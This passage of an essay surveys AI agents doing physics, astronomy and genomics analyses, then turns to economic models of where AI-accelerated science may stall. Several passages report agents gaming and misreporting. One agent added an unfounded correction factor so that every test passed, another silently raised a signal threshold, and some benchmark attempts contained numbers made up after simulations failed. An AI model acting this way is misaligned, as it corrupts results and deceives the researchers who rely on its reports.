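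The agent had also written a faulty test of how well its model fitted the data, which made every fit look nearly perfect. The fit only just passed a standard test. The first draft of the Lund jet plane analysis included a claim that the data ruled out the usual simulations "at high significance". A reviewing agent traced the claim to careless treatment of errors that affect many data points at once, and it does not appear in the final version.

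Across the analyses, Moreno and colleagues noticed that agents often described a problem correctly in their reports but didn't fix it. Some figures made no sense. Results also varied with the model. When the team repeated the Higgs analysis with Claude Fable 5, the best estimate was negative, though still consistent with theory given the large uncertainty. The team ran each model only once, so nobody knows how much one model's answers would vary between runs.

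Each analysis took roughly ten hours, on a subscription costing about $200 a month. The physicists wrote the prompt, gave or withheld approval at step 6, and judged the finished work. They did not check every analysis to the standard of their own publications, and they present most of the results only as evidence of what the agents can do.

### ALEPH data with a physicist in charge

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) kept much tighter control of their agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents wrote all the analysis code and most of the paper, but a physicist set each task and approved the important choices, including which events to use and how to combine the uncertainties.

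They measured thrust, which shows how closely the particles from a collision keep to a single line:

T = max Σ |pᵢ · n| / Σ |pᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the momentum of each particle, and n is the direction that makes the sum largest. T is close to 1 if the particles fly out in two narrow, opposite jets, and 0.5 if they spread evenly in all directions. Physicists use thrust to measure the strength of the strong force, and recent values from this method are lower than the world average.

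The agents selected 1,326,376 of 1,365,440 events that ALEPH recorded in 1994. They then corrected the thrust distribution for detector blurring, a step called unfolding. The result agreed well with ALEPH's own 2004 measurement, except at the very highest values. As with JFC, the agents had the published paper, and they also had older analysis code and internal notes.

During the physicist's checks, a plot of event directions showed too many events at one angle, and the team traced the excess to a particular part of the detector before continuing. Badea and colleagues also found that they had many unwritten expectations, such as what a sensible choice of bins looks like, and had to explain them to the agents over several rounds.

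### Collider-Bench

Neither of these projects shows how often agents fail, because each analysis is a single demonstration. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the same ten tasks, with three attempts at each and 2.5 hours per attempt.

The tasks came from four CMS searches for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical heavier partners of the known ones. An agent had to simulate such a particle, apply the selection described in the CMS paper, and predict how many events would land in each bin of a histogram. CMS's full simulation and internal code are not public, so the agents had to use approximate tools and fill gaps in the description. Their score was

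error = √( Σ (predicted − published)² / Σ published² )

If the published bins contain 30 and 10 events, a prediction of 60 and 20 has an error of 1, and so does a prediction of no events in either bin.

As a benchmark, a physicist did the tasks together with Claude Opus 4.7 and never had an error above 0.33. No agent working alone matched that reliably:

| Agent | Tasks with average error below 0.33 | Best task | Worst task | Cost per attempt |
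|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0.13 | 0.79 | $10.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 10 | 0.19 | 11.3 | $14.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 0.30 | 1.46 | $7.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 1.72 | $3.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0 of 10 | 0.80 | 157 | $0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 0.89 | 1,117 | $1.09 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the physicist's workflow included comparing the results with the published numbers, while the agents were told not to take those numbers from any source. The test also used Claude Opus 4.7, while the June version of the JFC study used the newer Opus 4.8.

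Agents were much better at predicting how events spread across the bins than at predicting the total. In Opus 4.7's worst task, the distribution had an error of only 0.04, but the total was typically about 12 times too high. The total depends on multiplying several numbers:

events = size of the dataset × production rate × share of suitable decays × share that pass the selection

Agents sometimes looked up the production rate for the wrong process or mass, or left it out of the final histogram. The code still ran and the plot looked sensible, so the agents had no sign of the mistake.

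Another language model then examined the records of 364 attempts and judged that 6% contained made-up results, such as numbers the agent typed in after a simulation had failed. Most of these attempts came from Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, and almost none came from the strongest models. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 found that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and fixed the code. But the new simulation did not finish in time, so the submitted numbers came from the faulty one.

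### Archives of closed experiments

Old experiments suit agents because their data are complete and often small by modern standards. The H1 detector recorded collisions between protons and electrons or positrons from 1992 to 2007 at HERA in Hamburg, the only high-energy collider to have produced such collisions. Bellis, Boyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* that H1's raw data take up about 75 terabytes and the version physicists normally analyse takes up 4 terabytes. The H1 collaboration has also kept its software, calibrations and more than 12,000 digital notes and documents.

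Expertise is harder to preserve. Much of the software for these experiments is in Fortran, a language few young physicists learn, and Bellis and colleagues warn that DELPHI's data could become unusable within a generation. At BaBar, a closed experiment in California, older members have retired or can't be reached, and younger ones have moved to other experiments. An agent can read decades of old code and notes much faster than a new student could.

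*Agent-Assisted Data Analysis* (Klest, 2026) describes using agents at Argonne National Laboratory to analyze data from the H1 experiment. One task was to run newly simulated collisions through H1's detector simulation, a program from the early 1990s that even its few remaining experts find difficult. The agents had it working after about an hour of back and forth. Klest began five analyses in parallel in early May 2026, and by mid-July the H1 collaboration was reviewing three of them.

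The agents still needed constant supervision, and they had the most trouble with poorly documented parts of the analysis. Agents can recover much of what a detector's experts wrote down, but not the knowledge they never thought to record. Those experts are also the people most likely to notice an agent's mistakes, so errors become harder to catch once the last of them leaves.

### Astronomy and genomics

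Astronomers have found the same gaps in written descriptions. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, asked agents to reproduce 14 published studies from public data. Separate agents read each paper, planned the work, wrote the code and checked the results. For 11 of the 13 papers from *Nature*, the agents had to make at least one choice that the paper left open, though some of these choices may have made little difference.

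In the fourteenth study, astronomers had found a concentration of old stars around the centre of our galaxy. The agents found it too, but did not reproduce its published size of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 9,000 light years). So the team listed the choices left open: three ways to select the stars, two areas of sky and two ways to treat distances. All 12 combinations ran without problems and gave sizes from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, but only one matched the published value.

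The decisive choice was a correction to parallax, the tiny shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. A measured parallax of 0.125 means a distance of 8 kiloparsecs, but adding the correction of 0.02 reduces this to 6.9. The correction was in the paper, and the agents had read it. They did not realise that it affected the size until they saw the 12 results side by side. (The preprint still has blanks where the names of the models and the number of runs should be, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.)

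In genomics, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes ClinGeX, an agent that gathers evidence about patients' variants. It cut the median time for assessing a variant against the clinical criteria from 60 minutes to 15 and helped people find more of the relevant evidence. The 60 minutes is close to the 54 that Stanford's reviewers needed in 2014. In a month of routine use, 11 experienced professionals from several medical centres gave feedback on 96 completed analyses. Like earlier software of this kind, ClinGeX can only gather evidence that already exists.

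Agents can fail even at retrieving the right data. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to retrieve virus sequences for 120 requests, three times each. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% for the weakest model to 91.3% for the best. If a project needed ten such retrievals and errors were independent, even the best model would get all ten right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy rose when the agents used a purpose-built retrieval tool instead of searching the databases on their own.

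### What still takes time

Klest's figures suggest that agents speed up only part of a physics analysis. An H1 analysis usually takes three to four years from start to publication, including about two years of work before the collaboration's review. Agents cut those two years to about a month. If the rest takes as long as before, the total falls to between 13 and 25 months, making the whole analysis only two to three times faster. Klest also had difficulty finding colleagues to act as referees, and running five analyses at once increases the number needed. Novak, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Publications*, expect the bottleneck to move to ideas, reviewers' time and trust.

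Reviewers cannot assume that a result is correct because it looks right. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising an agent for 12 working days while it wrote software that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent added a correction factor that made the program pass every test but had no basis in the theory. The program would have given wrong answers for a universe with slightly different properties, and the tests missed this because they all assumed the same universe. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which Claude Code raised the minimum signal strength from 7 to 8 without telling anyone. Codex followed the instructions and recorded one missed signal, at 7.97.

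The hardest mistakes to find are systematic errors, which shift all the data in the same direction. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) reports that agents reproduced 14 published X-ray measurements to within 3 sigma, but the values for how strongly the X-rays were polarised were all lower than the published ones, which suggests a shared cause. Finding such a cause usually requires knowing how the instrument behaves, as with the odd angle in ALEPH. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a case study with simulated collisions, explicitly does not claim that agents can choose all the relevant systematic uncertainties or replace a collaboration's review.

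Blinding is also weaker when analyses are easy to repeat. JFC's approval step protects a single run, but a physicist who disliked the result could start again with a different prompt or model. Someone who ran all 12 versions of the star study and reported only the one that gave 2.7 kiloparsecs would appear to have reproduced the original result exactly. With thousands of runs, the trials factor becomes large, and it is hard to calculate because the runs share the same data. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the list of 12 in advance and reporting every result. For a real discovery, the safest test is data that no agent has analysed, but LEP and HERA will produce no more data and the High-Luminosity LHC will not start until 2030.

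### How much to leave to the agents

Moreno and colleagues argue that particle physicists underestimate AI agents. Most earlier projects let agents write code only within steps that people had fixed in advance, so they could not show whether an agent could plan an analysis. JFC is mostly a set of written instructions, which its developers describe as unsophisticated, yet its agents usually chose methods similar to those of the original collaborations. LHC experiments have data for thousands of measurements that nobody has time to make. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a doctoral thesis based on ATLAS data, describes one demanding calculation that the student designed but left entirely to agents to program. The student could not have finished it during the doctorate without them.

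In *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics*, Badea, Bossi and colleagues (2026) prefer to give agents small tasks that a physicist can inspect one at a time. They worry about results that are merely plausible, and want physicists to make the choices that determine what a measurement means.

Both groups think experts must validate the results, so they disagree mainly about when. Checking at the end saves far more of the physicist's time, provided the mistakes are still visible by then. JFC's finished reports run to 50 or 100 pages, and a wrong production rate or an unused correction can be very hard to spot in one. For now, step-by-step supervision looks safer for any result people intend to rely on. Checking at the end makes more sense for a first pass through an archive that nobody would otherwise look at. Better evidence may come from a set of tests that Haichen Wang of Lawrence Berkeley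 National Laboratory presented at a meeting listed on HSF's *Agentic AI in HEP data analysis* page. The tests score agents on how they validate their work and how much supervision they need, as well as on whether the answer is correct.

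## Where AI-accelerated science might stall

AI agents can finish a particle physics analysis in about ten hours, but Klest had trouble finding colleagues to referee the H1 results. Researchers and economists disagree about whether shortages like this will hold science back for long, and which will matter most. Some expect the first limit to be human understanding, and others expect it to be a lack of new data. Several growth economists think it will be whichever necessary step AI improves least. Optimists reply that AI will soon improve that step too.

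### More papers, less understanding

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say they think AI could even slow science down. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures they cite. They call this the production-progress paradox. If they are right, a shortage of papers was not what held science back. They compare AI to extra lanes on a highway where traffic is held up by a tollbooth.

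Kapoor and Narayanan see human understanding as one bottleneck in science. A scientist can get accurate predictions from a model without learning why they are accurate, and this can keep a wrong theory alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe improved their predictions by adding more circles to the planets' paths. An AI system trained on their work might have improved the predictions further without revealing that the Earth moves. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect more mistakes. Their review found more than 600 papers, from about 30 fields, with errors in how researchers had used machine learning.

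The paradox is weaker evidence about AI than it first seems, because it began long before AI and has other possible causes. For example, the easiest discoveries may already have been made. The paradox does show that more papers need not mean more progress. Results sometimes have to wait for the theory needed to understand them. Astronomers could not turn Annie Jump Cannon's star classes into temperatures until physicists had the right theory.

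### Theorems their authors can't explain

Mathematics is a useful test of whether a lack of data or experiments is the only thing that can hold up a science. It needs no telescope or laboratory, and a computer can check every line of a proof written in a suitable formal language. If data and experiments were the only obstacles, mathematicians should have no trouble absorbing whatever AI produces.

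But theoretical computer scientists, who also work with proofs, are already having trouble. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their main conferences, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee worries that such authors won't be able to answer basic questions about their results.

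Submission volume is another concern. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members, even though each author could submit no more than five. Submissions grew even faster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

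STOC now requires authors to make their submissions public, with their names on them, and to record a video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must give the talk in person, and reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. Each video should last 20 to 30 minutes, so watching one for every paper on the list would take 555 to 830 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos and can use AI to check proofs and earlier work, but the committee wants people to make the final judgement.

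In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) instead recommends that journals and conferences require authors to describe in detail how they used AI. These descriptions would help a referee decide what to check, but the referee would still have to read the paper.

Some of the new papers in theoretical computer science solve problems that people had failed to solve, so in that sense the field is moving faster, not stalling. But it is short of people who can judge which results matter and explain them to others. How serious that is depends on what the result is for. Doctors could use a drug that works even if nobody knew why, but physicists already know that the LHC produces more top-quark pairs than predicted and want to know the reason.

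Human understanding will matter less if AI systems can build on each other's results. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger while people still choose the problems, because it is hard to choose the next question without understanding the last result.

### Busier scientists and narrower topics

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI can help individual scientists without helping science as a whole. The largest study of this question is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, checked its classifications against experts' labels, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. "AI" here includes older machine learning as well as today's language models.

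Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

The team measured the range of topics with software that represents each paper as a point in an abstract space, placing papers on similar subjects close together. A more varied set of papers covers a larger region of this space, and the AI papers covered a region 4.63% smaller than the others did. Engagement between papers that built on the same earlier work was also 22% lower, meaning that they cited one another less often. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

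The study cannot show that AI caused all of this. Scientists who adopt new tools early may be more ambitious or better funded, and would probably have published more anyway. The narrowing is also small. If AI users publish three times as many papers, they could cover more topics in total even if any given batch is slightly less varied.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Papers that used AI were more novel on average, both in what they studied and in how they combined earlier ideas, and they received more citations. The benefits depended on how researchers used AI. Papers that adapted it to a particular field's needs did especially well on citations and on novelty in what they studied. The two studies can both be right, because papers can each contain something new and still use the same few datasets.

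Geneticists concentrated on protein-coding DNA even before they had today's AI, which is partly why they missed the non-coding gene RNU4-2 for so long. AI could make this habit worse, since it works best with many examples to learn from. If it does, science will stall first in subjects that few people have measured, and publication counts won't show it.

### Theories waiting for data

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is much more optimistic about AI than Kapoor and Narayanan. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But he also asks what very intelligent AI would still lack.

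Amodei argues that a lack of data could limit AI-accelerated science. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories, he writes, but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. He doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. He adds that cells and animals take a fixed time to grow, that some systems are too chaotic to predict, and that laws and habits slow the use of new discoveries. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time.

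A bump in LHC data from 2015 illustrates how searching in many places makes a chance excess more likely. Both ATLAS and CMS found more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, as if an unknown particle were decaying into two photons. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) put the ATLAS excess at 3.9 sigma. At one mass chosen in advance, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 21,000 tries. But ATLAS had searched many masses and widths, and allowing for this raised the probability to about one in 56, or 2.1 sigma. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the trials factor, was roughly 370.

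Theorists had plenty of ideas about the 750 GeV bump in LHC data, and wrote some 500 papers trying to explain it, or about two a day (Commissariat, 2016, *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*). Journal editors had to choose among them (Yirka, 2016, *Diphoton bump at LHC leads to generation of hundreds of theoretical papers*). A physicist quoted by The Wire defended the rush, saying theorists had been looking for a clue beyond established theory for 30 years.

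In August 2016 both experiments presented new data. ATLAS had nearly four times as much as the year before. The significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a particle as strong as the first bump suggested should have reached nearly 8 sigma in the new collisions alone, but no signal appeared. *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (2017), which covers the full ATLAS data from both years, also found no excess at 750 GeV in the 2016 collisions.

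CMS's new data contained a different bump, at 620 GeV. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports a significance of up to 2.7 sigma for it, but less than 1 sigma after the physicists accounted for the range of signals they had looked for.

Amdahl's law shows how little faster analysis could have done. The dates here are approximate and follow the LHC's running schedule:

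| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| The LHC produces the 2015 collisions, from early June to early November | 22 |
| Physicists finish the analysis and announce the bump on 15 December | 6 |
| Physicists wait for new proton collisions, until early May | 21 |
| The LHC produces the first large batch of 2016 collisions | 10 |
| Physicists finish the new analysis and announce the result on 5 August | 3 |

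Physicists also analysed data during the other stages, but only nine of the 62 weeks were spent on analysis after the collisions had stopped or the team had closed the dataset. That share, p, is 9/62, or about 0.15, so even if this analysis had been instant, the whole episode would have been only 1/(1 − p), or about 1.17, times faster.

That limit is still too high. If physicists had announced the bump six weeks sooner, they would have waited six weeks longer for the accelerator to restart. Only speeding up the last three weeks could have brought the answer forward, so the real limit is about 1.05. The table leaves out the 500 theory papers because theorists wrote them while everyone was waiting, and having AI agents write 5,000 would not have changed the date of the answer.

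If the particle had been real, physicists would still have had to find out which of the 500 explanations was right. *The LHC di-photon excess at 750 GeV* (2016), a physicist's review of the episode, calls telling them apart a challenging task. It would have required measuring other ways the particle decayed, and so collecting more data.

Amodei's argument applies less well where good data already exist but haven't been analyzed. CMS found its surplus of top quarks in old collisions, and O'Ryan and Gómez found more than 1,300 unusual objects in Hubble's archive within days. Physicists can lack the measurement that would settle one question while having years of unused measurements that bear on others.

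### Weak links

Economists describe these shortages more generally. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) start with the old observation that farmers became so productive that food now makes up a small share of the economy, while services that are hard to speed up make up a large one. They argue that the same could happen with AI, so that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

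Their model treats an economy, or the production of ideas, as a set of tasks. In a simplified version, some of the tasks become s times more productive and the rest stay as they were. Output then rises by a factor of

Y = ((1 − p) + p × s^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here p is the share of the original cost spent on the improved tasks, and σ (sigma, unrelated to the sigma of particle physics) is what economists call the elasticity of substitution. It measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. A restaurant with twice as many waiters but no extra cooks can't serve many more meals, so σ is low. If σ is below 1, the tasks are "weak links", and the unimproved ones limit the total.

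When σ is 0.5, both exponents become −1 and the equation turns into Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 0, it turns into the rule that the slowest step sets the pace. Suppose 60% of the work becomes 100 times more productive:

| σ | Total output | Total output if the improvement were unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 15.8 | No limit |

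The same AI could do almost nothing for science or transform it, depending on how well computing can substitute for observations. Nobody has measured this for most kinds of research, and it probably varies from one question to another. The Dark Energy Survey could classify most of its supernovae from their brightness, so more computing largely made up for missing spectra. But identifying SN 2021yfj as the explosion of a stripped star required a spectrum.

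If the productivity of science is the product of its stages, a tenfold improvement in one stage raises the total tenfold, however slow the others are. This is the last row of the table, where σ is 1 and there is no bottleneck. People sometimes mistakenly use this formula to describe a bottleneck. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a summary of several theories, describes one that multiplies four stages together, and concludes that the weakest stage limits the whole.

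Charles Jones, one of the model's inventors, uses the example of software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he makes the same point about research, where computers can do enormous calculations but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the model to American history and then to the future. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do, so much of the gain from automation comes from giving tasks to machines that keep improving. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary by Markus' Academy, says automation explains about half of past growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026)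 reports that the paper's main forecast for AI is still modest, with output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth perhaps visible some time after 2100.

In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040, but the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, on the assumption that automation will come sooner than they expect. Both sides can accept the equation but disagree about how soon p, the share of work that AI improves, will get close to 1. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 60% to 90% lifts the ceiling from 2.5 to 10, and raising it to 99% lifts the ceiling to 100.

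The model explains stalls better than it predicts them. It fits the way the bottleneck moved from step to step in bubble-chamber work, but physicists could not have used it to predict how long each shortage would last. Alvarez's group greatly eased its shortage of measuring capacity within a decade, while astronomers are still short of spectra.

### Fewer tests for each discovery

The case against a lasting stall is that AI can also work on the slow steps, for example by reducing the number of tests a discovery needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) models research as a search through a huge number of possible designs. Each test costs money, so the order of testing matters. Researchers have traditionally used theory or intuition to decide what to test first, but in the model they can use AI's predictions instead.

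Suppose one of 1,000 designs works and a laboratory can test one a day. Testing the designs in random order would take about 500 days on average to find it. If a program can reliably rank the working design in its top 50, the average falls to about 25 days. The search becomes 20 times faster, even though the laboratory still tests one design a day. BTSbot and similar programs try to save telescope time in the same way.

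Agrawal and colleagues warn that much of the benefit of AI may never arrive without large investments in testing. If searches become 20 times shorter, researchers will want to start more of them, and the queue for the laboratory can grow again.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's models designed small proteins meant to bind particular targets, a common first step towards a drug. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised programs supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets.

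The other 287 had also looked good enough to test, and only laboratory tests could show that they didn't bind. RFdiffusion, an older specialised program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though a fair comparison would require testing on the same targets. GPT-6.2 did much better at redesigning parts of existing antibodies. In one set of 182 redesigned sequences, 70% still bound, probably because the starting point already worked.

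If each design has a chance h of working, independently of the others, the number a laboratory must test to be 95% sure of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − h)

| Chance that a design works | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 11% | 26 |
| 19% | 15 |
| 50% | 5 |

Early improvements in prediction save a lot of testing, but later ones save much less. They save money more reliably than time, because a laboratory can often test 26 proteins side by side about as quickly as 15. Even a protein that binds to its target may be toxic or have no effect on the disease.

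凤凰网 also reports that a newer OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer benchmark. Nobody will know how much of that lead carries over to real proteins until someone makes them.

AI can also improve the tests themselves. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a standard method of copying DNA in bacteria. People carried out its suggestions and sent back the results, and it revised the method over several rounds. The best version produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA, but the bacteria took just as long to grow as before.

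There is much less evidence that AI can speed up the building of large instruments. Neural networks in the CMS trigger already let an existing detector keep collisions it would have lost. AI might also shorten the design of a new accelerator, but digging tunnels, building magnets and getting several governments to agree would still take time.

### Where the history is a poor guide

Most tools in this history, from SKICAT to AlphaMissense, sorted data into categories people already knew. People still had to interpret the results, so interpretation became a bottleneck once sorting took little effort.

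Current AI can also do some of that work. According to *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, physicists reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in the interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, interactions physicists had studied for 40 years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer model that can work directly in scientific software and help researchers weigh evidence and decide what to investigate next. Agents like those in JFC also plan the analysis, which Alvarez's measuring machines never did.

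One good explanation can be worth more than hundreds of mediocre ones, because researchers can see from it what to test. The 750 GeV bump already had 500 explanations, so AI would need to supply better ones, not just more. Teller's explanation of muon fusion and Gold's of pulsars both led to quick tests that didn't need a new accelerator or a new kind of telescope. If AI comes up with more ideas of this quality, confirmation will get cheaper too, and the queues may not keep growing as they have in the past.

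Astronomy, particle physics and genomics are also a biased sample of the sciences. They are known for having more data than people can examine, so analysis was bound to become a bottleneck in them at some point. Scientists who study deep-sea animals or rare diseases often have too few observations, so AI that plans better observations might help them more than AI that analyses data faster.

The comparison is more reliable for physical limits. Better software does not make a distant supernova any brighter when astronomers need its spectrum, and it cannot stop a storm from closing the road to the Rubin Observatory.

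Organisations may also be slow to change. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares AI with computers, which businesses bought in large numbers for years before economists could see much effect on productivity. If the same happens in laboratories, AI could take a long time to speed up research even where there is no physical obstacle.

### What to expect by 2030

All four views allow for rapid progress somewhere, so impressive results alone won't decide between them. They differ about what should happen to the queues:

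| What limits science | What should happen by about 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | Papers multiply, journals and conferences restrict submissions further, and few new results change how scientists think | Scientists, or AI systems, regularly build on results that no person has fully understood |
| New data and physical tests | Fields with unread archives or quick experiments speed up, while particle physicists wait for the High-Luminosity LHC | AI settles major disputes in particle physics using existing data |
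| The step that improves least | Each gain exposes a new shortage, and whole projects finish only a few times faster | Whole projects, from first idea to confirmed result, become ten times faster in many fields |
| Nothing for very long | Shortages appear but shrink within a few years, as AI improves tests and chooses them better | The queues for spectra, referees and laboratory tests are as long in 2030 as in 2026 |

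Amodei's forecast fits partly in the second row and partly in the fourth, because he expects data to limit AI at first but expects AI to get around many of these limits later. He predicts a tenfold acceleration in biology, which would count against the weak-link view if it happened.

Biology will probably be the first field to show clearly whether AI is learning to choose better experiments, because a laboratory can test a new protein within weeks. If it is, the share of designs that bind to their targets should rise well above 11% in the next year or two. A harder test is whether the time from a first design to a treatment that works in patients also falls. Clinical trials take years, so even a large improvement might be only partly visible by 2030.
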